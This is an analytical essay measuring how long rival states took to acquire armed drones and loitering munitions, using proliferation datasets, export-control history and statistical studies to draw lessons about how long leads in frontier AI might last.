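# How Fast Rivals Copy Military Autonomy, and What That Implies for Leads in Frontier AI

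## What does it mean to copy military autonomy, and how is the delay measured?

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon or vehicle to navigate, or to find and strike targets, without continuous human control. States have approached it step by step, mostly with uncrewed machines that a person still steers remotely. The United States first struck a target with an armed drone, the Predator, in 2001. The delay before a rival had an armed drone ranges from a few years to more than two decades and counting, depending on the rival and on what counts as having one.

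Governments that lead in AI have a reason to care how quickly rivals copy military autonomy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a temporary lead is a period in which one developer, state or coalition has AI capabilities that its rivals lack. Several strategies for managing advanced AI depend on such a lead lasting long enough to be useful. The history of weapons provides examples of leads that ended, with dates.

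In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande predict that the first country to build good software for coordinating drone fleets will gain an advantage comparable to the first nuclear power's, which they say lasted a generation. Yet the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did. Both figures can be right only if "a generation" is the time a rival needed to achieve something other than a first working copy, such as an arsenal of similar size or reach.

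Most of the evidence here comes from three classes of weapon. An armed MALE (medium-altitude, long-endurance) drone is a large, reusable, uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons, such as the American Predator and Reaper or the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. A loitering munition is an expendable drone that can search or wait for a target and then destroys itself in the strike. Many sources also count one-way attack drones as loitering munitions, though these usually fly a long, set route to their target. Better guidance, propulsion and payloads are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles, according to *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An uncrewed ground vehicle is a land vehicle with no crew aboard, either remotely driven or autonomous.

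### Three lags

The diffusion lag is the time between one actor's first operational use of a technology and another actor's first operational use of an equivalent. The copying lag is the part of that time before the follower has a working equivalent, whether it built, bought or stole it. The adoption lag is the time between having a working system and using it at scale in trained units. The adoption lag can continue long after the diffusion lag ends, because a single strike ends the diffusion lag but is weak evidence that an air force could do the same every day.

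An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of dates. State A flies a prototype armed drone in 1990, fires a missile from it in a test in 1996 and uses it in combat in 2000. Its rival B has a working copy in 2006, uses it in combat in 2009 and has trained squadrons flying it routinely in 2015. The delay, in years, is then:

| Clock starts at A's | B's first working copy (2006) | B's first combat use (2009) | B's use at scale (2015) |
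|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (1990) | 16 | 19 | 25 |
| First test (1996) | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| First combat use (2000) | 6 | 9 | 15 |

By the definitions above, the diffusion lag is nine years, the copying lag six and the adoption lag nine (2006 to 2015). A writer could truthfully report a lag of six years to argue that weapons spread fast, or twenty-five to argue that they spread slowly.

First operational use is a reasonable place to start the clock because it is usually public and is when rivals learn that the weapon works in war. But State A had a tested weapon for four years before using it in combat, so a clock that starts in 2000 understates how long A was ahead. AI has the same ambiguity, since a developer may have a model for some time before releasing it. A short lag can also overstate the speed of copying if B began its own programme in 1995, because the lag would partly reflect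 parallel invention.

The end event is even harder to date. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a country-by-country list from a British campaign group, often gives several candidate dates for one state. British crews were flying American armed Predators over Iraq in 2004. Britain began flying its own Reapers over Afghanistan in October 2007, and one of them carried out the first British strike in May 2008. Britain's lag behind the United States is about three, six or six and a half years, depending on which event counts. Iran had an armed drone in service around 2014, but its first known strike came in 2016. Palestinians reported strikes by Israeli drones from 2004, and Israeli officials first admitted to them in July 2022.

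China makes and exports armed drones on a large scale, but Drone Wars finds no indication that it has ever used one to strike anyone in a conflict. Iraq received Chinese drones in early 2015 and used them against the Islamic State that December. If only a combat strike counts as operational use, Iraq's diffusion lag ended in 2015 and China's is still running, even though it makes the drones. That can't be a sensible measure of who has caught up. For a state that has not been at war, entry into service is the better end event, and each lag estimate should state which event it uses.

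Open sources also tend to record events late. Nigeria's purchase of Chinese armed drones became public in January 2015, when photographs of a crashed one appeared on social media. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*, a teaching text on arms control, says that tracking who has acquired military drones is almost impossible with unclassified sources, and that several tracking projects have shut down. Many recorded dates are therefore the latest the acquisition could have happened, and the true copying lags are somewhat shorter than the recorded ones.

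Economists who study the spread of civilian technology use similar words for different things. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimate adoption lags for 31 technologies in 139 countries and get an average of 41 years. Their adoption lag starts at a technology's invention and ends with its arrival in a country, so it includes time that the definitions above assign to copying, or to the years before the leader's first use. They also describe a usage lag, which is a neat way to handle use at scale. If x is the intensity with which a country uses a technology, the usage lag of country c in year t is the number of years u for which

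x_US(t − u) = x_c(t)

The usage lag is how many years ago the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Vietnam reached the 1980 American level of personal computers per head in 1994, a lag of 14 years. The public figures aren't good enough to measure this properly for armed drones, because doing so would require flying hours or trained crews by country and year.

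The gap between using a technology and being able to make it is widest for AI. *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to reach countries around the world, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Those users depended on an American company that could have cut off their access, and hardly any of their countries could have built an equivalent. The lag of days therefore measures how quickly the service reached customers, not how long rivals would need to build their own.

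### How much of it is autonomy?

Military autonomy can be divided into four degrees. Under remote control, a person flies or drives the machine over a data link and decides when to fire. With automatic navigation, the machine steers itself, for example by following coordinates the operator entered beforehand. With automatic terminal guidance, the operator picks a target, and the weapon tracks and follows it by itself during the last stretch of the attack. With autonomous target selection, software compares sensor data with a stored profile, such as a radar's emissions or the shape of a tank, and the weapon attacks whatever matches.

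These do not fall into a simple order. A one-way attack drone on a set route may need no pilot, yet it does not select its target, because a person chose the coordinates before launch.

There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, says the Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that it is unclear how broadly the Pentagon reads "groups". In June 2026 a presidential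 memorandum ordered an update within 90 days of the Pentagon directive that contains these definitions, and CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the munition that hits them. That would change the date assigned to the first autonomous weapon, even if the weapons themselves stayed the same.

Even under a fixed definition, the date is hard to find. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as requiring a person to approve each strike, but many appear to have a latent ability to attack on sensor data alone. Analysts often describe the Israeli Harpy, an early loitering munition that attacks radars, as an autonomous weapon, though it is unclear whether anyone has used it in its autonomous mode. The difference between a supervised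 weapon and an autonomous one may be a setting that outside observers can't see. CSIS has written both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

Most of the armed drones in the best proliferation data are remotely piloted. Drone Wars counts reusable medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) aircraft and leaves out one-way attack drones, and Bode and Watts use the current Reaper as their example of a system that people pilot and control from afar. Figures for how fast armed drones spread therefore measure the spread of platforms (aircraft, data links, weapons and crews) much better than the spread of autonomy. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's figure of around 40 states with armed drones in the early 2020s is not a count of states with autonomous weapons. This is a real weakness for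 a comparison with AI, because autonomy is the part of these systems that most resembles an AI model, and its spread is the most poorly dated.

### Ways to get a copy

Followers seldom literally copy. Some design their own drones. Russia's Orion entered service in 2020 after many years of development, and Turkey built up its drone industry after it failed to obtain American models. Other states produce a foreign design under licence or with local changes. Algeria manufactures a modified version of a drone from the United Arab Emirates, and analysts suspect that Pakistan's Burraq is a Chinese type built under licence. Buying is by far the most common route. Drone Wars counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Poland instead leased Reapers, which contractors flew at first, and Turkey offered Bosnia two TB2s as a gift, but a tax problem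 held them up.

Capture and espionage are harder to document. The Somali armed group al-Shabaab seized a crashed TB2 in November 2024, but getting a wreck to work is difficult, and producing copies is harder still. Many analysts thought that a drone Iran displayed in August 2023 looked like a clone of the Reaper, but the resemblance doesn't show whether Iran took one apart, stole drawings or arrived at a similar shape for similar reasons. Spying can also yield knowledge without a weapon, as when American and British agencies hacked into the video feeds of Israeli armed drones. Open records probably understate theft, because a stolen design comes with no contract or delivery ceremony that would date the transfer.

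Whether a country buys or builds its systems affects which lag is long. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and had them in combat that autumn, so its copying lag after ordering was only a few months. That speed led observers to suspect that Turkish contractors were flying them, in which case Azerbaijan's own adoption had barely begun. Adoption may also never follow a purchase. According to an American military report, crashes and maintenance trouble had left Iraq with one working Chinese drone by 2019. Building at home tends to lengthen the copying lag, and sometimes the project is abandoned. Indonesia worked on its own armed drone for at least seven years before cancelling it in 2022, when it already had Chinese ones in service.

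### Unfinished lags and missing demand

A simple average of known delays will be too short because it includes only the states that have already obtained the weapon, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose that ten states might want a weapon that its inventor first used 25 years ago. Four obtained it, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and six still don't have it. The average delay for the first four is 12.5 years. But the other six have already waited 25 years each, so even if they all obtained the weapon tomorrow, the average for all ten would be (50 + 150) / 10 = 20 years. Averaging the known delays 12 years after the first use would have given just 7.5 years, based on two states.

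The bias is worse when someone compares old weapons with new ones. A weapon that first saw combat four years ago cannot have a completed lag longer than four years, so recent technologies almost automatically appear to spread quickly. Fink and colleagues report that adoption lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. Much of that fall is probably real, but a technology that appeared in 2005 has not existed long enough to show a 50-year lag.

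One decent remedy is to measure how long the first rival, or the fifth, took to get the weapon, because later adopters cannot change that number. Another is to calculate, for each year, what share of the states still without the weapon obtain it that year. States that never obtain it then stay in the calculation for as long as anyone observes them.

A state's delay in getting armed drones is evidence of how hard they are to get only if the state was trying to get them. In 2020, neither Germany nor India had any, so a list of owners would not have distinguished the two. Germany could have bought them but spent years debating whether doing so was ethical and legal, and it agreed to procure them in 2022. India had been trying to build its own for more than a decade and to buy American ones for many years. It closed its domestic project in January 2024 and signed a contract for American drones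 that October, with delivery expected in 2029.

Studies have found that the factors that lead states to seek drones differ from those that determine whether they obtain them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that states facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, while a state's technological capacity was a strong predictor of whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tracked both the pursuit and the acquisition of armed drones from 1994 to 2019, and found that states seeking status were more likely to pursue them. Similarly, Drone Wars suggests that Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought their drones for prestige. If so, their delays reflect fashion more than military competition.

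A government with a lead in AI needs to know how long a capable rival that badly wants to catch up would take. The closest match in the weapons record is the time from a state's decision to pursue a weapon to its first working example. This measure covers India, which had decided to pursue the weapon, but not Germany in 2020, which had not. But these decisions are often secret and rarely have a single date, so for most states the usable starting point is still the leader's first operational use, combined with some judgement about whether the follower was trying.

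## How long did armed drones take to spread?

This section measures the spread of armed drones from November 2001, when an American Predator carried out its first strike in Afghanistan. The US Air Force had first deployed a squadron of Predators, unarmed, over Bosnia in 1995, according to *Drone Proliferation* (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2000 the United States began flying them over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism chief, pushed to arm them so that a sighting could lead straight to a strike. The United States tested Predators with Hellfire missiles in early 2001 and planned to deploy the missiles by 1 September. Technical problems delayed the deployment, and the United States rushed the missiles out after the attacks of 11 September.

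The step from first armed test to first strike therefore took less than a year. A rival had much more than that step to copy, because the Predator could stay up for 24 hours while its crew controlled it by satellite, and the United States had been using it for six years. Measuring from its use in Bosnia would add six years to every lag below.

### The dates

The table covers the first 27 states to appear on Drone Wars' list of states with armed MALE drones. Each date is the state's first known strike or entry into service. Where neither is known, the date is the first delivery or public sighting. The last column is that year minus 2001.

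| State | First use, service or delivery | Origin of the drone | Years after 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2001, first strike | Own design | 0 |
| Israel | 2004, first reported strikes | Own design | 3 |
| United Kingdom | October 2007, Reapers over Afghanistan | United States | 6 |
| China | Between 2011 and 2015 | Own design | 10–14 |
| Iran | About 2014, in service | Own design | 13 |
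| Iraq | Early 2015, delivery; December, first strike | China | 14 |
| Nigeria | January 2015, photographs of a crash | China | 14 |
| Pakistan | September 2015, first strike | Probably a Chinese licence | 14 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2015, deliveries begin | China | 14 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2015, reported acquisition | China | 14 |
| Turkey | March 2016, delivery; September, in combat | Own design | 15 |
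| Egypt | 2016, satellite images | China | 15 |
| Jordan | 2016, acquisition | China | 15 |
| Kazakhstan | 2017, acquisition | China | 16 |
| Algeria | 2018, in service | Modified Emirati design | 17 |
| France | December 2019, first strike | United States | 18 |
| Qatar | 2020, in service | Turkey | 19 |
| Russia | May 2020, in service | Own design | 19 |
| Serbia | July 2020, delivery | China | 19 |
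| Azerbaijan | Autumn 2020, in combat | Turkey | 19 |
| Ukraine | April 2021, in service | Turkey | 20 |
| Indonesia | 2021, in service | China | 20 |
| Morocco | September 2021, delivery | Turkey | 20 |
| Turkmenistan | October 2021, military parade | Turkey | 20 |
| Ethiopia | Late 2021, photographs and satellite images | China, Turkey, Iran | 20 |
| Kyrgyzstan | December 2021, delivery | Turkey | 20 |
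| Somalia | December 2021, disputed reports | Turkey | 20 |

China's date is the least certain in the table, and it matters most for comparing rivals. Drone Wars doesn't give one. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) found that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. By 2015 the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, included China in its list of countries with armed drones, according to Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016). China therefore probably acquired them between 2011 and 2015. The later limit is fairly firm, since Chinese-made armed drones were reaching Iraq and Saudi Arabia in 2015. The only precise official date is for a larger successor, the GJ-2, sold abroad as the Wing Loong II, which entered Chinese service in 2018, according to the South China Morning Post. Using 2018 would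 give China a lag of 17 years, but by then it had been selling armed drones to other governments for several years.

On these dates, China was 10 to 14 years behind the United States, Iran about 13 and Russia about 19. Measured to the first strike instead, Iran's lag is 15 years and China's is undetermined. Russia's first strike is hard to date. Some reports say its Orion drone struck targets in Syria during tests before 2020, and the footage of Orion strikes in Ukraine that the Russian defence ministry released in March 2022 looks to Drone Wars like a splice of different recordings. If the war in Ukraine was the first real use, Russia's lag was about 20 years.

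Russia was still importing armed drones from Iran two decades after the first Predator strike, even though it had a large aerospace industry and armed drones of its own. American officials said in July 2022 that Iran was preparing to send the drones. The deliveries reportedly included six Mohajer-6 aircraft, one of which Ukraine recovered from the Black Sea that September.

The time taken varied just as widely among US allies. Israel took three years and Britain six, but France took 18, almost as long as Russia. France had been flying unarmed Reapers since 2014 and began arming them in late 2019. It carried out its first strike two days after its first test launch, so engineering difficulty was not the cause of the delay.

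### Fifth, tenth, twenty-fifth

Measuring the time until there were a given number of operators avoids the censoring problem. The fifth operator arrived in 2014 or 2015, depending on the date used for China, which is 13 or 14 years after the first. The tenth arrived in 2015, after 14 years. The twenty-fifth arrived in 2021, 20 years after the first and six or seven years after the fifth.

The dates for the tenth and twenty-fifth operators hold up reasonably well when the doubtful cases are removed. Drone Wars UK counted 26 possessors in its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), but thought the fleets of Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan might not be working. Removing those four and Somalia moves the twenty-fifth operator to 2022 but doesn't change the date of the tenth, because none of the five became operators before 2016.

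The sources disagree more about which countries belong on the list than about how many do. The table has ten operators by the end of 2015, and Fortune's list from early 2016 also has ten, but only eight names match. Fortune has Somalia and South Africa, while the table has Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Counts for the end of the decade also differ. Horowitz and colleagues' 2020 essay implies 21 countries by the end of 2019, and the table has 16. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), at Bard College in New York State, could confirm armed drones in only 12 of the 95 countries with military drones of any kind. Some of the gap comes from definitions, such as whether a small armed drone or an appearance in a parade counts, and some comes from evidence. For example, CNAS named Myanmar among China's customers in 2017, but Drone Wars leaves it out. A rank date taken from any one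 of these lists could easily be wrong by a year or two, but not by ten years.

### Why the start was slow and the rise steep

As late as June 2014, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* named only the United States, Israel and Britain as users of armed drones. Drone Wars UK's *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread* (November 2026) lists 20 operators at the start of 2021, 43 at the end of 2023 and 54 in November 2026. The group also counted 26 in May 2022, 34 in March 2023 and, in *Armed Drone Proliferation*, 48 in March 2025.

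The share of states still without armed drones that acquire them each year is a better guide to pace. Assuming the world has about 195 states, that share was roughly 0.1 per cent a year from 2002 to 2013, 1.3 per cent from 2014 to 2020, about 4.5 per cent from 2021 to 2023, and about 2.5 per cent since. The levels mean little because the denominator includes many states that have never wanted an armed drone. The changes are more informative. The share rose more than tenfold after 2013 and more than threefold after 2020, then fell.

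Both jumps coincide with a new seller. Drone Wars UK found that nine of the eleven countries that gained armed drones between 2013 and 2018 got them from China. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which draws on SIPRI's records of arms sales, shows that China delivered 181 drones to 13 countries from 2008 to 2018, and that 163 of them could carry out strikes. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan received about 71 per cent of China's drone exports. Fortune attributed the growth to Chinese models being cheaper and easier to obtain than American ones.

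After 2020 the main seller was Turkey. Drone Wars UK counts 28 new operators in the past five years, 21 of which imported their drones from Turkey. CNAS's later dataset covers 633 transfers of armed and unarmed drones between 1995 and 2023. It records 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries since 2018, of which Turkey made 65 per cent, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. Because the dataset counts sales, repeat customers appear more than once, so these figures are a better guide to who dominates the market than to how many states have acquired armed drones.

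Low prices were part of Turkey's appeal as a supplier. Morocco agreed in 2021 to pay $70 million for 13 Bayraktar TB2s (around $5 million each), and Poland $270 million for 24 (around $11 million each), with missiles, ground stations and training. Canada's contract for 11 American SkyGuardians, the successor to the Reaper, came to $1.8 billion (around $160 million each) with ground stations and initial weapons. The packages differ, and the American aircraft is much larger, but a government that wanted an armed drone that could circle over insurgents did not need a SkyGuardian.

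Turkey also delivered quickly. Drone Wars gives order and first-delivery dates for seven buyers of the TB2. Their median wait was a little over one year, ranging from a few months for Azerbaijan to two years for Kuwait. Niger signed in November 2021 and had six aircraft in May 2022. Buyers of American drones wait far longer. Canada signed in December 2023 and expects deliveries to begin in 2028, and Denmark ordered in July 2025 for delivery in 2028 and 2029. Washington approved a sale to Taiwan in 2020, and the first two aircraft arrived in mid-2026, apparently without weapons.

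Demand changed too, and its effect is hard to separate from that of supply. Drone Wars UK judges that TB2s turned the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in Azerbaijan's favour in autumn 2020, and the three busiest years of the spread began a few weeks later. Many of the new owners had wars at home. By early 2024, 15 countries had used armed drones for strikes inside their own borders and 12 had used them in other states. Slow, defenceless aircraft work best against insurgents, so armed drones suited many governments that could not match the United States in other military technology. These governments had presumably wanted armed drones for years before anyone would sell them any.

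The recent slowdown has several possible causes, and Drone Wars UK does not choose between them. Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the TB2, may lack the capacity to fill orders while maintaining fleets around the world. The market may be close to saturation, and at least two states appear unable to pay for contracts they have signed. One is Angola, which ordered Turkish drones in March 2023; reports in late 2024 blamed the delay on its finances. Governments may instead be waiting to see whether one-way attack drones are the better purchase. The spread has fallen well short of some forecasts. In May 2014 the news site Defense One ran an article entitled *Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within Ten Years*, but ten years later fewer than 50 countries had them.

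### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Export controls contributed to the slow start. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among supplier states, dating from 1987, to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It covers rockets, missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres. Those that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms that far fall into Category I, and members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for requests to buy them. Those with the range but not the payload fall into Category II and are much easier to export.

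These rules covered drones because most drones in 1987 looked more like missiles than aircraft, Horowitz and colleagues explain in their full essay in the magazine Majalla. They flew one way, as targets for testing missiles, or made very short surveillance flights. That reason soon went out of date. A Predator or Reaper can fly for many hours and return, but it still fell into Category I, so the United States sold very few. Between 2001 and 2019, it supplied armed drones to Britain in 2007 and France in 2019.

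China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it says that it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits. It also attached fewer conditions to its sales than the United States did. A policy that Washington issued in February 2015 required buyers of American drones to follow international law and not to use them for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition to a customer that broke the terms. Governments that disliked those conditions could now buy from China instead, as could American partners that Washington had kept waiting. CNAS counted Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq among the buyers of a Chinese drone of roughly the Reaper's class.

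CNAS concluded in 2017 that American restraint had not significantly slowed the spread of drones and had reduced the United States' influence, sales and ability to operate smoothly with its partners. Horowitz and colleagues reached a similar view in 2020, adding that the restrictions had put democratic allies at a disadvantage. The claims about these harms are well supported. The claim that restraint did not slow the spread is weaker, because it rests mainly on the years after China began to sell. For about a decade before that, no state except Britain managed to buy an armed MALE drone, and countries that already had the unarmed aircraft waited a long time for weapons. Italy is the clearest case. It flew unarmed Predators from 2005, won American approval for armed Reapers in 2015 and had them in operation only in late 2023. Italian budget problems and political opposition account for the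 delay after 2015. We cannot know what would have happened if the United States had exported armed drones freely in the 2000s, but it is hard to believe that Jordan, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would have waited until 2015 or 2016 to get them.

The controls seem to have delayed buyers only until another seller was willing to supply them, and to have done little or nothing to stop countries from building their own drones. China, Iran, Turkey and Russia all developed their own designs. In Turkey's case, the American refusal seems to have encouraged the industry that now leads the export market, contrary to the policy's aim of non-proliferation. As a side effect, manufacturers also learned from the numerical threshold how large a drone they could build and still export easily.

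The later loosening of American export rules gives a rough test of whether easier exports speed up the spread. The United States spent four years trying to persuade other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, including Britain, Canada, France and Germany, to exempt drones. They refused, and in July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the rules unilaterally, treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which is less restricted. Horowitz and colleagues expected this to speed up the overall spread and erode non-democracies' market advantage. The spread did speed up, but mostly through Turkish sales. The Emirates won approval for armed Reapers that same year, but the Biden administration paused the sale, and they bought 20 Turkish TB2s instead. American supply mattered less once buyers could get an alternative within a year at a fraction of the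 price.

In 2025 Washington went further and moved to designate large drones as aircraft, according to a Reuters report discussed in Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians*. The change would take the drones outside the regime's missile rules and help Washington sell hundreds to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, objects that other states will now reinterpret arms control agreements to suit themselves. It wants international controls on armed drones, and SIPRI notes that no binding instrument on them exists. Both Drone Wars UK and CNAS accept that restraint by one supplier fails when others sell freely, but CNAS concludes that the supplier should sell to its friends, while Drone Wars UK wants all suppliers to stop.

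### What the statistical studies found

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz built the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and used it to compare explanations based on what states want with those based on what they can do. They found that security threats and technological capacity both helped explain which states got drones. They also found that democracies and autocracies were more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. They suggest that democracies and autocracies each have their own incentives to do so.

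The 2022 study by Horowitz and colleagues follows countries over time, so it can show how a factor's influence changes. Regime type had no significant effect on whether a country pursued or obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which eased the supply shortage much more for non-democracies than for democracies. According to their 2020 essay, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones from 2011 to 2019. Of the 18 countries that acquired them in that period, 11 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were not democracies when they bought.

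The dates in the table mostly support this account. Of the nine states it adds from Iraq in 2015 to Kazakhstan in 2017, all but Turkey flew a design that was Chinese or probably Chinese. But only three countries, all democracies, had obtained armed drones before 2011, so the finding that regime type had no significant effect on acquisition in that period rests on almost no events and can't show that regime type was irrelevant. The 2011 turning point is also a little early for the deliveries, which cluster in 2015. And the rise of the Islamic State increased demand for armed drones in and around Iraq at about the same time as China's supply grew. The study helps by including terrorism among the possible causes, but timing alone cannot fully separate the effect of Chinese supply from that of the war.

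Drone sales after 2019, which the data don't cover, are some evidence for the supply explanation. If non-democracies were ahead only because their main supplier preferred them or because democracies could not get American drones, their lead should shrink once a supplier sells to both. Turkey sells to both, and has delivered TB2s to Poland, Romania, Albania and Croatia as well as to Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger.

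The same purchases make the 2017 finding on technological capacity look dated. Capacity was a good predictor of who would have the most sophisticated drones when a state had to build them or be a trusted customer of the United States. Burkina Faso and Mali have since reportedly received the Akinci, a bigger and deadlier Turkish model than the TB2, and money and a willing seller now seem to be enough to own a sophisticated drone. Capacity still matters for making drones. Taiwan's own design suffered crashes in 2021 and 2023, and Poland may not continue with the MALE drone it was developing.

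### What a date on the list leaves out

The current list has 54 entries, and eight more states are close to joining it. At least eight of the 54 are doubtful, and without them the total would be about 46. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought their drones for display. Jordan, unhappy with its six Chinese aircraft, put them up for sale and has reportedly withdrawn them from service. In Somalia, Libya and Sudan, it is unclear who flies the drones or who owns them. Spain agreed in November 2023 to buy missiles for its Reapers, but Drone Wars gives no date for when they were ready to fire.

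It is not always clear who owns or controls the armed drones in a country. Somalia's interior minister said on television in September 2022 that Turkish drones were active against al-Shabaab, but its defence minister denied it three months later. Turkey then told UN investigators that the drones belonged to its own base in Mogadishu and that it had not transferred any. Libya's entry refers to an airbase under the Libyan National Army. Drone Wars doubts that this faction has the expertise to fly such aircraft, so contractors probably fly them. Akinci drones appeared in satellite images of an Egyptian airbase in 2026 and may belong to Sudan. In all these cases the drones have spread, but the ability to use them may have stayed with the supplier, who could withdraw it.

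Many fleets are tiny. Kazakhstan acquired two Wing Loongs. Albania and the Maldives each acquired three TB2s, which they use to patrol borders and the sea. Niger received its drones before it had finished training pilots or building a drone base. By comparison, President Obama had ordered an estimated 506 drone strikes by early 2016, according to figures CNAS collected, which exclude wars in which the United States had large forces on the ground. The list gives Albania and the United States one entry each. Almost none of the dates in the table show when a rival could do what the United States was doing in 2010.

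Control by satellite is part of that difference. A drone that depends on a direct radio link has to stay within reach of a ground station, while a satellite link lets a crew fly it from another continent. The Predator had a satellite link by the mid-1990s. The defence publisher Janes reported that Chinese state television had described an exercise in which a unit flew Wing Loong IIs at long range from mobile stations with satellite antennas. The broadcast called this "a new combat pattern" that the unit had developed that year. China's forces did not have that aircraft until 2018, so if the practice was new to all of them, and not only to that unit, China's lag for this capability was more than 20 years. Chad instead bought Ankas from Turkey in 2023. According to Janes, they had bulges for satellite antennas, which would let them operate over the far north of the country from its capital.

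Even good armed drones have limited use in wars between strong militaries, which makes the long lags of Russia and China harder to interpret. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that armed drones would rarely win wars between states because air defences can shoot them down. The war in Ukraine has largely supported their argument. Ukraine's TB2s often struck Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but by late summer they were rarely seen, and observers had verified the loss of at least eight. When commentators and American senators urged the United States to send Reapers, American officials and Ukrainian pilots replied that Russia would shoot them down. A government planning for that kind of war had less reason to hurry, so some of Russia's 19-year lag may reflect low priority rather than an inability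 to build armed drones.

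## How long did loitering munitions take to spread?

Loitering munitions are much cheaper than armed MALE drones, and the idea is older than the armed Predator, but for about thirty years few states took much interest. *One way attack* (Gettinger, 2023) traces the class to 1973, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began work on drones that would circle until an enemy radar came on and then dive into it. The designers left out the remote pilot to save money. "We don't want a man in the loop," an Air Force general told Congress in 1975. Budget cuts and increasingly complicated designs kept this project and its successors from producing a weapon that troops could use.

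Germany also explored the idea early and dropped it, according to *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* (Aviram, 2025), a paper from an Israeli security institute. Israel and Iran carried on. Israel Aerospace Industries unveiled the Harpy, a drone that homes in on radars, in 1986. It probably entered service in 1991, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence. Also in 1991, the Pentagon cancelled Tacit Rainbow, an American missile for a similar job, before production began.

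Loitering munitions have no clear first combat use from which to measure their spread. American special forces bought 1,000 Switchblades, a loitering munition that one soldier can carry, between 2012 and 2020, and fired up to 400 of them in Afghanistan. Azerbaijan reportedly used Israeli loitering munitions in border skirmishes in 2016, according to SIPRI's *Arms transfers to conflict zones*. Azerbaijan's lag was about four years if measured from Switchblade's introduction in 2012, and 25 years if measured from the entry into service of Israel's Harpy. The earlier start is fairer here because Israel had a working weapon all that time.

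The early weapons had few customers partly because they were built only to hunt radars. That is useful to a state that expects to fight an enemy with air defences, but most of the governments that later bought armed MALE drones were fighting insurgents. According to Gettinger, loitering munitions took on a wider role only from the early 2000s, with portable types for infantry and long-range Iranian types.

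### China and the Harpy

China expected to face Taiwanese and US Navy radars, and it bought the Harpy early. Shichor (2005), in *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, dates the negotiations to the mid-1990s and reports that Israel had sold China about a hundred Harpies by 1999, for $55–70 million. The Harpy contained no American technology. Washington disliked the sale but did not explicitly object. In July 2002 the Washington Times reported that observers had spotted several Harpies in a Chinese exercise opposite Taiwan.

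Washington took a harder line on upgrades. Israel agreed in 2003 to renew China's spare parts, and Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. By December American officials had concluded that Israel was upgrading them, possibly with sensors that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off. They insisted that Israel stop the work and keep the parts. The Arms Control Association reported that the dispute was unresolved in June 2005, when Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, raised concerns on a visit to Israel. Shichor expected that the pressure would end Israeli arms sales to China, but thought China would eventually build its own version.

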